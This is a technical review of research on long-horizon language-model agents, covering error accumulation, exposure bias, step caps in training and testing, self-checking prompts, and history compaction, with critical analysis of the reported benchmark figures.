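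The score was 50% with the history unedited. Rewriting the history to show the agent entering the correct value, while the grid still contained the wrong one, lowered the score to 44%. Leaving the mistake visible and adding a note that identified it and gave the correct value raised the score to 66%. A neutral note of the same length had no clear effect. The improvement came mostly from the one entry that the note corrected, so it is mainly evidence that the models were able to use a correction. The fall to 44% matters more for the remedies above, because it shows that a history that looks correct can be worse than one with a visible error.

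In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues used AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, and varied both whether a database update happened and whether a message reported that it had succeeded. When the update had not happened, a false success message cut task completion from 45% to 28%. When the update had happened, the success message raised completion from 38% to 49%. The failure message also stated explicitly that no data had changed, so the two messages differed in more than accuracy. Still, a history-cleaning method that works on the running sum could do harm in an environment where the effects of mistakes persist.

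### Evidence from realistic runs

Sinha and colleagues manually searched failed runs that another group had annotated, looking for self-conditioning, in which an agent repeats earlier mistakes until the run fails. They estimate that this happened in about 48% of the failures in ALFWorld (simulated household tasks), 33% in WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 20% in GAIA (research questions that require tools). In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results.

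These percentages show how common the pattern is, but not its cause. An agent can also repeat a mistake because it lacks the skill to do anything else, and it would then do so even with no earlier errors in its history. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that whether a step in these tasks is correct is often a matter of judgement, so they rely on the synthetic task for their main result.

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), agents doing software engineering got the next step wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

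Differences in difficulty could produce a gap of this size without any self-conditioning. Suppose 90% of steps belong to easy tasks, with a 1% error rate, and 10% to hard tasks, with a 45% error rate, and that no error affects any later step. A wrong step then usually comes from a hard task, so the next step would be wrong about 38% of the time after an error and 3.6% of the time after a correct step. Researchers have to plant errors in otherwise identical runs to identify the effect of the error itself.

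*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on writing controllers' radio messages, using either each model's own earlier messages or the correct ones as the history. Across all the prompts, a correct history made no significant difference to ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with the reference text, and only five of the nine models improved. Under one over-specified prompt, however, performance collapsed when the models worked from their own messages and recovered when they had the correct ones. A simpler overlap measure improved for all nine models, but correct messages also show a model the reference style, which would raise overlap whether or not its own mistakes were a problem. Self-conditioning as large as in the running-sum task may therefore not appear in every multi-turn task.

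### Exposure bias and training on mistakes

Researchers studied a related problem, exposure bias, before language-model agents existed. Exposure bias is the mismatch between the correct histories in a model's training examples and the imperfect ones the model produces in use. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) traces it to 2015 work on text generation and to Ross and colleagues' 2011 analysis of imitation learning.

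The 2011 analysis shows how costly the mismatch can be. Suppose an agent has a chance ε of leaving the expert's path at each step and, in the worst case, gets every later step wrong. Leaving at the first of H steps then costs H mistakes, leaving at the second costs H − 1, and so on. The expected number of mistakes is at most

ε × (H + (H − 1) + … + 1) = ε × H(H + 1) / 2

If an agent has a 1% chance of going off course at each step and never recovers, it makes about 0.55 mistakes on average over 10 steps and 2.1 over 20, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the mistakes. If the agent can get back on course within a fixed number of steps, the total grows only in proportion to length.

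Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, a training method that aims for this better case. The learner acts, an expert supplies the right action for each situation the learner reaches, and those examples are added to the training data. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies it to language-model agents. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) uses a variant in which the learner starts a task and an expert model finishes it. That paper also measures how far agents drift from their training data and finds that the drift grows as a run goes on.

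Exposure bias should lower accuracy when a mistake leads to an unfamiliar situation, such as a half-broken program. Self-conditioning can lower accuracy even in familiar situations, as when a model gets a running total wrong and then does worse on the next addition. Both problems are reasons to train on histories that contain mistakes, and in 2015 Ranzato and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning as a way to do this for exposure bias.

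Whether a model can learn to correct itself from examples of mistakes seems to depend on where the mistakes come from. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted artificial errors into chains of reasoning and used supervised training to teach models to spot and correct them. The training hardly improved performance, even on simple tasks. When a model did notice its own error, it often repeated the same wrong answer. Wu and colleagues attribute these results to differences between the artificial errors and those the models actually make.

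Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model before and after reinforcement learning. They placed both versions in the same situations, then sampled and scored 16 actions from each. One task was FrozenLake, a grid that the agent must cross without falling into holes, where a program can calculate the value of every move. In the other, the model wrote code over several turns and automatic tests scored it. For some comparisons, they planted a wrong action immediately before the step they scored.

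| | FrozenLake | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary situations in which the trained version acted better | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| Situations after a planted error in which it acted better | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Tasks completed after a planted error, before training | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Tasks completed after a planted error, after training | 51.3% | 38.5% |

Reinforcement learning improved the model's actions after mistakes but not its ordinary actions, which perhaps became slightly worse. This fits the first explanation for the steady accuracy of Qwen3's thinking models. But the planted action changed the agent's position or code as well as the history, so the trained version may just have become better at repairing damage. Researchers could test self-conditioning directly by repeating the rewritten-history experiment on one model before and after reinforcement learning, with software storing the correct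 total so that only the errors in the history varied.

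## Agents allowed more steps than in training

Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved an agent's actions mainly after a mistake, but an agent can recover only if it has steps left. Researchers can give it more steps by raising the step cap at test time while keeping the tasks the same. This tests interaction scaling rather than length extrapolation.

### What a higher cap can change

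If an agent does not know its step cap, its first ten steps under a cap of 30 are the same as its steps under a cap of 10, given the same random choices. Raising the cap can therefore change the result only in runs that the lower cap would have cut short. When a task counts as complete only if the agent stops and gives an answer, those runs would have failed under the lower cap, so raising the cap at test time can increase the success rate or leave it unchanged, but cannot reduce it except through random variation between runs.

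Allowing an agent more steps than in training can lower its success rate. If the evaluator scores the final state of the environment whether or not the agent has stopped, an agent that has finished the task may keep acting and spoil the result. Success can also fall if the agent knows its cap and behaves differently from the start.

*Learning from Trials and Errors* (2026) tested agents that had to put several objects in their places. With a cap of 30 steps, they succeeded 51.5% of the time and often failed because they ran out of steps. Success rose sharply with a moderate increase in the cap, then fell slightly at 100 steps. The paper attributes the fall to errors that accumulate in longer runs. If that is right, some agents must have completed the task and then undone it, unless they knew about the higher cap and acted differently because of it. The slight fall could also be noise.

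Raising the cap in training has a different effect, because it changes which runs the agent learns from.

### Asking an agent to check again

*Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) studied agents on WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites such as a shop, a forum and a map service. The agent used the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. At each step it saw the current page, wrote some reasoning and chose an action, such as clicking, typing, going back or stopping with an answer. It could take up to 30 steps, although most tasks need only about six.

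When the agent signaled that it was finished, the harness prompted it to look at the page again and either confirm its answer or continue. One check raised the success rate on 62 tasks from 23.8% to 26.1%, and further checks raised it to at least 28%. In one run, the agent had stopped at an address book because the page showed the right address, although the task was to change the address. After the prompt, it clicked the button to edit the entry.

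The cap stayed at 30 throughout, so the gain came from using steps the agent already had. The four-point gain is also small, equal to two or three of the 62 tasks, though the figures are averages of three runs.

Shen and colleagues compared allowing more steps with two ways of spending more computation on each step. Prompting the agent to think for longer before acting changed its action only 15% of the time, mostly by reordering subtasks, and the success rate levelled off at about 26%. Taking a vote among several candidate actions used the most computation and helped the least. They argue that the agent can get new information from the website by taking another step, whereas thinking for longer only reorganises the information it already has.

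Too many checks lowered success again. The agent sometimes changed a correct answer into a wrong one, and its results on the map tasks got worse. Whether a check helps depends partly on how often the agent is right to begin with. If a check corrects a share f of the wrong answers and spoils a share b of the right ones, it changes the success rate from p to

p′ = p × (1 − b) + (1 − p) × f

An agent that is right 24% of the time (p = 24%) gives about three wrong answers for every right one. A prompt to check its answers helps as long as b, the share of right answers the check makes wrong, is less than about three times f, the share of wrong answers it corrects. For an agent that is right 80% of the time, the check helps only if f is more than four times b. The same prompt could therefore help a weak agent and harm a strong one.

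If each check had the same probability f of correcting a wrong answer and the same probability b of spoiling a right one, the success rate would level off at f / (f + b) as checks were repeated. A rise followed by a fall implies that later checks corrected a smaller share of wrong answers or spoiled a larger share of right ones, unless the fall is noise from a small test.

### Training with caps of 5, 10 and 20

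Shen and colleagues then trained agents under different step limits and tested them all with a limit of 30 steps. They used a simple form of reinforcement learning that trains the agent only on its successful runs.

The agent trained with a cap of five steps learned quickly, then got worse with further training. In testing it often stopped too early, although it had 25 more steps available. This is probably because a run entered the training data only if the agent finished within five steps, so every example trained it to stop by then. Its prompt also did not mention the cap, so the agent had no indication that the limit had changed.

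A cap of five steps also excludes every task that needs six or more, which is a large share of this benchmark. The agent therefore trains on shorter tasks as well as shorter runs, and some of its failures may have been failures to extrapolate to longer tasks. Shen and colleagues also point out that fewer and shorter successful runs leave less data to train on.

The agent trained with a cap of 20 steps took detours in its successful runs, and training rewarded the detours along with the useful steps. Shen and colleagues read the runs and found that the agent at first treated going back and trying random links as good moves. It learned slowly and became more reliable only after several rounds. The longer cap helped on the content management system, where the agent has to search for things, but made little difference on the forum.

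### Raising the cap during training

To avoid both problems, Shen and colleagues started with a low cap and raised it as training went on. They first compared two schedules on the 62 WebArena tasks. One added a single step per round, starting from 10. The other set the cap in round i to

cap = min(10 × i, 30)

which gives 10, 20, 30 and then 30 for the rest of training. After ten rounds, the faster schedule reached 32.3% success and the slower one 29.5%. Ten rounds of adding one step take the cap only to 19, so the two agents also finished with very different caps. The gap is fewer than two tasks.

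The larger experiment used 812 WebArena tasks and 427 tasks from WebVoyager, which runs on real websites. Shen and colleagues trained a separate agent for each benchmark on model-generated tasks, and again tested every agent with a cap of 30 steps.

| Training cap | WebVoyager | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| Fixed at 10 | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| Fixed at 30 | 45.2% | 19.0% |
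| Raised from 10 to 30 | 64.8% | 26.1% |

Only the agent trained with a fixed cap of 10 steps was allowed more steps in testing, where the cap was 30. It did better than the untrained model on both benchmarks, and also better than the agent trained with a cap of 30. Training an agent with the same cap it will have in use is evidently not enough to make it use the steps well.

On WebVoyager, the schedule capped runs at 10 steps for one round, 20 for the next two and 30 for the remaining nine. It differed from the fixed cap of 30 only in the first three rounds, yet its final result was almost 20 points higher. With the fixed cap, the agent's runs quickly grew longer and its success rate fell below that of the untrained model. Starting with short runs seems to have taught the agent to finish tasks before it had enough steps to explore aimlessly.

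The schedule's advantage over the fixed cap of 10 is less certain. The schedule scored 5.7 points higher on WebVoyager and 2.3 points higher on WebArena, but each result appears to come from one training run, and sampling error alone could produce the 2.3-point gap.

The change in run length during training is consistent with this account. Runs kept getting shorter with a cap of 10 steps, but with the rising cap they got shorter at first and then longer, with more backtracking and new searches. In one task, the agent had to find the baking temperature in an apple pie recipe with at least four stars and more than 50 reviews. Early in training, it kept returning to the first recipe it found. The fully trained agent gave up on a recipe it could not open properly, rejected another that listed no temperature, and went back to the list to find one that met all the conditions.

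### Agents that rely on spare steps

*Agent RL Scaling Law* (2025) varied the cap on interactions in both training and testing. Its models solve competition mathematics problems and can write and run Python code, with each run counting as one interaction. When a model reaches the cap, the harness inserts a notice and the model finishes by reasoning alone. Reaching the cap therefore does less harm than it does in website tasks, where the agent may have no answer to give.

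The study trained models with 2, 4 or 8 interactions per problem and tested them with 1 to 16, averaging scores over 32 attempts at each problem. More interactions in testing raised the scores on all four sets of problems, though the gains became small between 8 and 16. Models trained with more interactions also gained more from a high limit in testing. With 16 interactions in testing, the model trained with 8 beat the one trained with 2 by more than ten points on one pair of competitions and by about seven on the other. With only one interaction in testing, models trained with many could do slightly worse than those trained with few.

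A separate comparison suggests that training with a higher limit on interactions does more than teach a model to use the extra ones. The table gives the average score of a 32-billion-parameter model on seven benchmarks.

| | Tested with 2 interactions | Tested with 4 interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with 2 | 34.2% | 35.7% |
| Trained with 4 | 39.3% | 38.2% |

Training with 4 interactions helped even when the test allowed only 2. Changing the test limit made little difference to either model. Most of these benchmarks have 30 problems, so one problem is worth more than three points on its benchmark, and the differences of 1 or 2 points between columns mean little.

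The paper also finds that in over 90% of correct answers involving code, the model ran code only once, even when it could have run it more often. It suggests that poor code early in training made multiple attempts unrewarding, so the models learned to make a single good call. This is hard to reconcile with gains that continue up to eight interactions, unless the competition problems need more calls than the problems behind the 90% figure.

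Zhu and colleagues found that giving agents fewer steps than in training did more harm. They counted a task as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeded. On a multi-turn coding task, reinforcement learning raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 48.3% to 59.0% with the full limit of ten turns. With a quarter of the turns, the trained model scored 29.2% and the untrained one 34.0%. Training had apparently made the model depend on having time to fix its mistakes.

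The training method BudgetMix draws a different cap on turns for each group of training attempts, from a tenth of the maximum up to the full amount, and states the remaining turns in the prompt. Across four tasks, two model sizes and three training algorithms, it improved scores over conventional training by an average of 7.5 points at a quarter of the maximum cap and by about 1.3 points at the full cap. The conventionally trained agents also saw the remaining turns during the test, so this information was not enough to match BudgetMix without practice at using it. No test went above the largest training cap, and nobody has shown that mixed caps help agents use more turns than they had in training.

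### How much of a long run an agent imitates

The length of the runs in supervised training data also affects when an agent stops. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to work at a command line by imitating about 59,000 completed runs of a stronger model. They compared versions trained on the first 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens of the stronger model's side of each run. With only the first 4,000 tokens, the agent doesn't see how a long job ends.

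The researchers then gave each agent eight attempts at every task in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line jobs.

| | 4K | 8K | 12K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 24 | 25 | 29 | 26 |
| Training time (hours) | 10 | 22 | 35 | 51 |

Dang and colleagues report that agents gave up too soon at 4K, persisted usefully at 12K, and persisted too long at 16K. On one task, repairing an old Fortran build that has to fail before the agent can fix it, agents succeeded in two of eight attempts at 4K and seven of eight at 16K. Agents probably stopped early at 4K because the only endings in the training data came from short runs, much as with the web agent trained under a cap of 5.

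The evidence for excessive persistence is weaker. Successful runs averaged 10.8 turns at 12K and 12.7 at 16K, but the average would also rise if the agent began solving tasks that take more turns. Comparing runs of the same task avoids this problem. On a text-editing task, the 8K agent succeeded in five of eight attempts, averaging 13 turns, and the 16K agent succeeded in three, averaging 23. But the 4K agent averaged 28 turns, which does not fit a pattern of persistence increasing from 4K to 16K. With eight attempts per task, Dang and colleagues treat differences of one or two successes as noise.

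They also tried training in stages, by taking the 8K agent and continuing its training on the longer runs with 16K tokens kept. This produced 123 successful attempts, compared with 110 when they trained at 16K from the beginning. Using only the three-quarters of those runs to which the 8K agent assigned the highest probability raised the total to 126. Most of the improvement therefore came from training in stages, as it did for the web agents, though the staged agent also received extra training on the long runs.

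### Gains over many hours

*EdgeBench* (2026), from the ByteDance Seed research group, measures how scores change when agents work for hours on one task. Its 134 tasks include scientific data analysis, software engineering, optimisation, formal mathematics and games. The agents can test their work locally and submit it to a hidden judge for feedback as they go. The table gives average scores out of 100 for three of the five models in the main experiment.

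| Model | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 49.8 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 31.0 |

Each doubling of the time added less than the one before. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 6.7 points between two and four hours and 4.1 between four and eight. The paper fits the averages with the curve

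S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

where S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time at which the average score reaches half of that ceiling, and β sets how abruptly the score rises. Plotted against the logarithm of time, this is an S-shape. It fits the averages very closely, and curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the scores up to 12 hours to within about a point.

The paper derives the curve from a model in which the solved parts of a task help with the rest, so progress depends on both the share solved, x, and the share remaining. Progress per unit of log time is proportional to x × (1 − x). The data clearly show diminishing returns, but the close fit does not confirm this explanation for them, because other S-shaped curves with different justifications fit almost as well. Their typical errors were between 0.39 and 0.40 points, compared with 0.72 for a straight line in log time.

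The smooth curve is also an average across tasks. Scores on individual tasks stayed flat for hours, jumped or fell. In one task, an agent had to reproduce the published analysis of the first detected gravitational wave. It submitted 224 versions in 12 hours, and only 27 improved its best score by at least a tenth of a point. The largest jump came between the fourth and fifth hours, when the agent concentrated on the part of the analysis that counted most toward the score.

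More time also gives an agent more chances to succeed by luck. To separate luck from accumulated work, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 either one continuous 12-hour run or six separate two-hour runs, and kept the best of the six. Over 17 tasks, the continuous run averaged 43.0 and the best of the six short runs averaged 36.1, so the agent was building on its earlier work. This result is the strongest evidence here that current agents can make use of long runs.

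These curves show scores over elapsed time rather than steps, and the models' training lengths and caps are unknown. Agents can also waste extra steps by stopping early or by damaging their own work, but the curves show neither. The harness prevents agents from stopping early, and the score at any time is the best so far, so later damage cannot lower it.

### Stopping early, wandering and undoing correct work

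Raising the step cap at test time does not help an agent that stops well below the cap with its task unfinished. One of the web agents of Shen and colleagues, asked to find a software project created in 2022, found one from 2021, noted that the year was wrong and submitted it anyway. *Failing to Explore* (2026) finds that models often settle for a solution that is easy to find but inferior, and *UltraHorizon* (2025) finds that some models submit too early and others too late.

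Prompting agents to check their work again can help when they are allowed more steps. Shen and colleagues also tried this on agents trained with a rising step limit and found that it helped most early in training, when the agents still tended to stop too soon.

Wandering agents use their steps without making progress. Some of the web agents returned to the search engine whenever an action failed, several times in one run, instead of trying another menu or filter on the site. Such a run can look the same as one where the agent needs more time, since both reach the step cap with the task unfinished. Raising the cap further helps to distinguish them, because the agent that needed more time will begin to complete tasks. Counting completed subgoals is better where the task allows it, since it shows progress before the end.

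An agent can undo correct work and finish with a worse result than it had earlier. In several failed runs, the 16K terminal agent wrote a working script, noticed a small formatting problem and broke the script while trying to fix it. A success rate based only on the final result would count such a run the same as one that never came close to succeeding. Recording the best intermediate score as well as the final score distinguishes the two.

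Keeping a copy of the best version so far would prevent much of this damage. The stronger agents in *EdgeBench* did this and restored the copy when a change made things worse. They knew which version was best because the judge scored each submission. A web agent that has changed its answer three times usually has no score, so it has to rely on the same judgement that led it to change the answer.

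## Changing what the agent sees as the run grows

If a harness keeps the whole history of a run, the input at step 50 may be unlike any input from a training run that ended at step 10. Agents might fail beyond their training length because of this unfamiliar input rather than the number of steps. If so, a harness that keeps the input short and uniform should help, even without further training.

The model chooses its action at step t from π(a | F(h_t)), where h_t is the history of the run and F is whatever the harness does to that history before the model reads it. If F(h_t) late in a long run resembles the inputs in training, step accuracy should be as high as it was early on. Success would still fall with task length, but only as much as it does under the constant-error baseline.

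Shorter inputs can also help for reasons unrelated to training length. A full history may overflow the context window and end the run, and models often use information less well when it is buried in a long text. Better performance with shorter inputs is therefore not enough to confirm the hypothesis.

### Full and compact views of the same tables

Nie and colleagues tested the idea on their table-processing workflows, where the model picks each operation from two candidates. The full view shows the contents of every table made so far. The compact view shows the contents of only the table that the correct next operation needs, and lists the others by name, marked "available". The tools still work on the complete tables, so only the prompt changes.

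Switching the model trained on four-operation workflows to the compact view, without retraining, raised its completions from 5 to 20 out of 20 at eight operations and from 0 to 18 out of 20 at sixteen. A fresh set of sixteen-operation workflows gave the same result. Correct-prefix accuracy from step 5 onward rose from 50.4% to 98.3%, enough to complete the last twelve steps about 81% of the time without retries. So what the model learned from four-operation workflows was enough to complete most sixteen-operation ones when it was given the compact view.

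But an 8-billion-parameter model with no training on these workflows improved almost as much, from 0 to 16 of 20. Since this model had no training length on these workflows to exceed, the compact view must do more than keep the input similar to what a model saw in training.

This view reveals the correct answer. In a chain, each table feeds exactly one operation, so a model can always choose correctly by picking the candidate whose input table appears in full. Building the view also requires the correct next step, which a harness in real use would not know.

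Nie and colleagues therefore tried other prompts with the model trained on four operations. One prompt named the required input table without hiding anything. Another printed the two newest tables, a rule a real harness could follow.

| Prompt | Correct-prefix accuracy | Sixteen-operation workflows completed |
|---|---|---|
| Full view | 67% | 0/20 |
| Full view, input named | 88% | 7/20 |
| Two latest tables | 78% | 0/20 |
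| Compact view | 98% | 17/20 |
| Compact view, input named | 99% | 19/20 |

Naming the input accounts for part of the benefit, but hiding the other tables still made a large difference when both prompts named the input. The model never saw such a hint in training, so it may not have made full use of it.

In a second test, on different workflows, the model did better with the view of the two latest tables. It completed 4 of 20 workflows, compared with none in the full view, and its step accuracy averaged 92%. It is unclear why accuracy was so much higher than in the first test. Prompts averaged 396 tokens on four-operation workflows and 430 on sixteen-operation ones, so the input hardly grew. Step accuracy was 98% over the first four steps, then 91%, 91% and 88% over the following blocks of four, whereas in the full view it had fallen to 53% by the last block. The short input thus removed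 most of the decline, though the list of table names still grew. At 92% per step, the constant-error baseline predicts about five completions out of 20, so the accumulation of errors can explain most of the remaining failures.

Nie and colleagues found that adding irrelevant text did little harm. They added eight extra tables of 32 rows each to the full view of eight-operation workflows, which lengthened the average prompt from 542 tokens to 2,390, more than twice the 1,024-token limit on the model's training examples. Correct choices fell from 138 to 136 out of 160, and completed workflows from 8 to 7 out of 20. Some smaller additions cut completions to 4, so the counts are noisy, but they did not decline steadily as the prompt grew.

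This result counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, that any unfamiliar input hurts performance. No operation used the extra tables, so the model could ignore them. The workflow's own tables probably cause the trouble, because the model has to infer from them which operations it has already done.

### Training in one view and testing in another

To separate the effect of an unfamiliar view from the effect of length, Nie and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on sixteen-operation workflows in one view, then tested it on workflows of the same length in another. They repeated each training run three times. The table shows how many of the 50 workflows the model completed in each repetition.

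| View in training | Tested in full view | Tested in compact view | Tested with two latest tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45, 49, 35 | 24, 50, 46 | – |
| Compact | 0, 0, 0 | 50, 50, 50 | – |
| Two latest tables | 2, 2, 2 | 50, 50, 50 | 38, 44, 43 |

Switching a model trained in the compact view to the full view cut its completions from 50 to none, even though task length stayed the same. This is the study's strongest evidence for the hypothesis. Models trained in the full view mostly handled the compact one.

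A model trained in the compact view could have learned only to match the printed table to a candidate, which doesn't work when every table is printed. This can't be the whole explanation, because the models trained on the two latest tables also failed in the full view, and the choice of those two tables doesn't depend on the correct answer.

Nie and colleagues also built a task in which the model had to filter the current table if it contained a negative number and sort it otherwise. The compact view always printed the current table, so the table's presence gave no clue to the right choice. Models trained in the compact view made all 100 test choices correctly in that view, but only 59 of 100 in the full view, where guessing would score 50. Models trained in the full view scored between 49 and 52 even when tested in the full view. The compact view therefore made this task much easier to learn,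 apart from any benefit at test time.

In a small trial, training on both views did not make a model reliable in both. A model trained on equal numbers of full and compact examples completed 10 of 10 workflows in the compact view but 1 of 10 in the full view. A model trained only on full-view examples completed 8 of 10 in the full view. The mixed model had seen half as many full-view examples, so more training might close the gap.

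*FoldAct* (2025), which concerns search agents that summarise their own history, takes a more direct approach. It adds a term to the training objective that penalises the model for acting differently on the shortened history s_t and the complete history h_t:

D_KL( π(· | s_t) ‖ π(· | h_t) )

The term is zero when the model gives every action the same probability in both cases. *FoldAct* also describes how training with summaries can collapse. Poor summaries leave out important information and lower the reward, which makes the model worse, so it then writes poorer summaries.

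Some changes of view do less damage. *MEMENTO* (2026) trained an agent to continue from its own notes in a fresh window, then tested it with a harness that also kept the turns since the latest note, and accuracy rose slightly. Nie and colleagues also found a different pattern when they trained a 27-billion-parameter model on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. After training in the compact view, the model completed 8 of 30 runs in the full view and 6 of 30 in the compact one. After training in the full view, it completed 7 of 30 in the full view and none in the compact one. They constructed the views differently in this experiment, and the counts are small, but models trained on compact inputs evidently don't always fail on full ones.

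### Rebuilding the input at every round

Chen, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *IterResearch*, built a web research agent whose input stays roughly the same size however long it runs. In each round, the model reads the question, its own report on what it has found so far, and its last action with the result. It then writes some reasoning, a new version of the report and the next action, which may be a search, a visit to a page, some Python code or a final answer. The harness discards everything else:

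next input = (question, new report, latest action and its result)

The agent has to put anything it will need later into the report. It runs on Qwen3-30B-A3B with a window of about 41,000 tokens. Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 110,000 example runs averaging only 3.7 rounds, then used reinforcement learning with runs capped at 32 rounds. The reward for each action in a successful run shrank by 0.5% for every round between that action and the answer, so training favoured short runs.

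They then tested the agent on 200 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, with caps from 2 to 2,048 rounds. Raising the cap beyond the 32 rounds used in training increased the share of correct answers from 15.2% to 42.5%, a large gain for 200 questions. The headline result is a rise from 3.5% to 42.5%, but the 3.5% comes from a cap of two rounds, which barely allows a search.

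Chen and colleagues report inconsistent figures. Their main text gives 5.5% and 50.1% for caps of 2 and 2,048, while the abstract gives 3.5% and 42.5%, and the appendix repeats the 42.5%. The 42.5% fits better with their score on the full benchmark, which was 37.3% with a cap of 256.

With the cap at its highest, 2,048 rounds, the agent used only 80.1 rounds on average, so at most 4% of runs could have reached the cap. Most of the improvement came as the cap rose from 16 to 128. Chen and colleagues describe a 64-fold extrapolation because the highest cap was 64 times the training cap, but the average run was only about 2.5 times as long as the training cap.

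They interpret the slow growth in average run length as a sign that the agent searches more efficiently when allowed more rounds. This seems unlikely, since the model's weights were fixed and its input apparently did not include the cap on rounds. The average would level off anyway once most runs had ended with an answer.

Some of the gain may come from having more chances to find the answer. Three separate runs of 32 rounds would use at most 96 rounds, not many more than the 80 that the long runs averaged. If every question had the same 15.2% chance in each short run, at least one of the three runs would succeed on 39% of questions. The true figure would be lower because some questions are much harder than others. The agent would also still have to recognise the right answer. A direct comparison, like the one in *EdgeBench* between one 12-hour run and six short ones, would show how much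 the agent gains by building on its earlier findings.

Chen and colleagues compared the agent that rebuilds its input with one that kept its full history. Both had the same training data, and the full-history agent had a larger window of 64,000 tokens. The rebuilding agent averaged 49.1% across six benchmarks, against 36.5% for the full-history agent. Rebuilding the input seems to help short runs about as much as long ones. The rebuilding agent led by 12 points on BrowseComp, where it wrote an average of 376,000 tokens per question. On three benchmarks where it wrote only about 30,000 tokens per question, it led by 11 points on GAIA and 16 on the other two.

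Part of that gap came from the training data rather than the input. The full-history agent's average rose to 41.9% when Chen and colleagues replaced some of its training data with runs from the rebuilding agent. They also tried the rebuilding design on OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 without any training, and it raised their BrowseComp scores by 12.7 and 19.2 points over the usual full-history prompting.

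### Running out of room

An agent that keeps its full history may stop improving because its context window fills up, whether or not the input has become unfamiliar. *AgentFold* (2025) describes an agent that condenses its own history as it works. That agent's accuracy kept rising up to a cap of 256 turns, while a GLM-4.5 agent that kept its full history stopped improving after 64 turns, as its context filled.

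*Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gave full-history agents a large enough context window to avoid this problem. The paper's own agent can open a branch for a subtask, such as checking one lead. When the subtask is finished, the harness replaces the steps in the branch with a short summary. This agent has a window of 32,000 tokens and can open up to ten branches. Sun and colleagues compared it with an agent that summarises its history whenever the window is full, and with two agents that kept their full history. All four used the same 36-billion-parameter model and the same standard reinforcement learning. The scores are for 150 questions from a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents.

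| Agent | Before training | After training | Tool calls per question after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, 32,000-token window | 28.6% | 44.6% | 5.5 |
| Full history, 327,000-token window | 47.8% | 54.0% | 10.2 |
| Summarising, 32,000-token window | 38.6% | 52.7% | 18.0 |
| Folding, 32,000-token window | 42.0% | 56.7% | 16.0 |

After training, the folding agent led the small-window full-history agent by 12 points. Giving the full-history agent a larger window closed more than 9 of those points, leaving a gap of about four questions. Most of the benefit of condensing on this benchmark therefore came from not running out of context window. Rewards designed to teach good folding raised the folding agent's score further, to 62.0%.

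Before training, folding and summarising both did worse than keeping everything in a large window. Models apparently have to learn to work with a condensed history, at least in these formats. Sun and colleagues used the same limits in training and in this comparison, so it does not test extrapolation.

### Summaries between rounds of reasoning

*Reasoning Cache*, published in February 2026, applies the same principle to single mathematics and science problems, with no tools or environment. The model reasons for up to 16,000 tokens, writes a summary of one or two paragraphs, and discards the reasoning. In the next round, it reads only the problem and the summary. Only the answer from the last round counts. The model never has to reason for longer in one round than it did in training, however many rounds there are.

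In training, the model receives summaries from earlier rounds, writes several new attempts from each one, and is rewarded for each correct answer. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored nearly 70% on the November 2025 problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition, with a budget of 512,000 tokens, compared with 40% at 16,000. On IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems, accuracy rose from 41% at 16,000 tokens to 58% at 256,000.

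The larger token budget is 32 times the training length, but the test ran at most about ten times as many rounds as training. The budget allows 32 rounds, and training ran three at a time. In its later stage, training also started from stored summaries, so each pass through the data added as many as three more rounds. The 40% starting point also matches the untrained model's single-round score of 39.8%, so some of the rise may come from training rather than the extra rounds.

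The procedure alone improved the untrained model considerably, raising its HMMT accuracy to 56.7% after twelve rounds. To test whether the summaries mattered, the researchers also had models start each round from the full text of the previous attempt. The table gives HMMT accuracy after twelve rounds, with each trained model having been trained in the format it used.

| What the model starts from in each round | Untrained | Trained |
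|---|---|---|
| A summary | 56.7% | 66.3% |
| The full previous attempt, to improve | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| The full previous attempt, to check and correct | 46.7% | 62.1% |

Summaries gave the best results. For the untrained model, they added 17 points to the single-round score of 39.8%, while the other two methods added 10 and 7. After training, the methods were closer, and starting from the full attempt gave more than four-fifths of the improvement that summaries did. *Reasoning Cache* attributes the advantage of summaries partly to shorter input, since a full attempt plus a new one exceeds the length the model is used to, and partly to the removal of distracting text. The experiment does not separate these explanations. Summaries that gave only the answer did worse than those with a couple of paragraphs on the approach and the findings.

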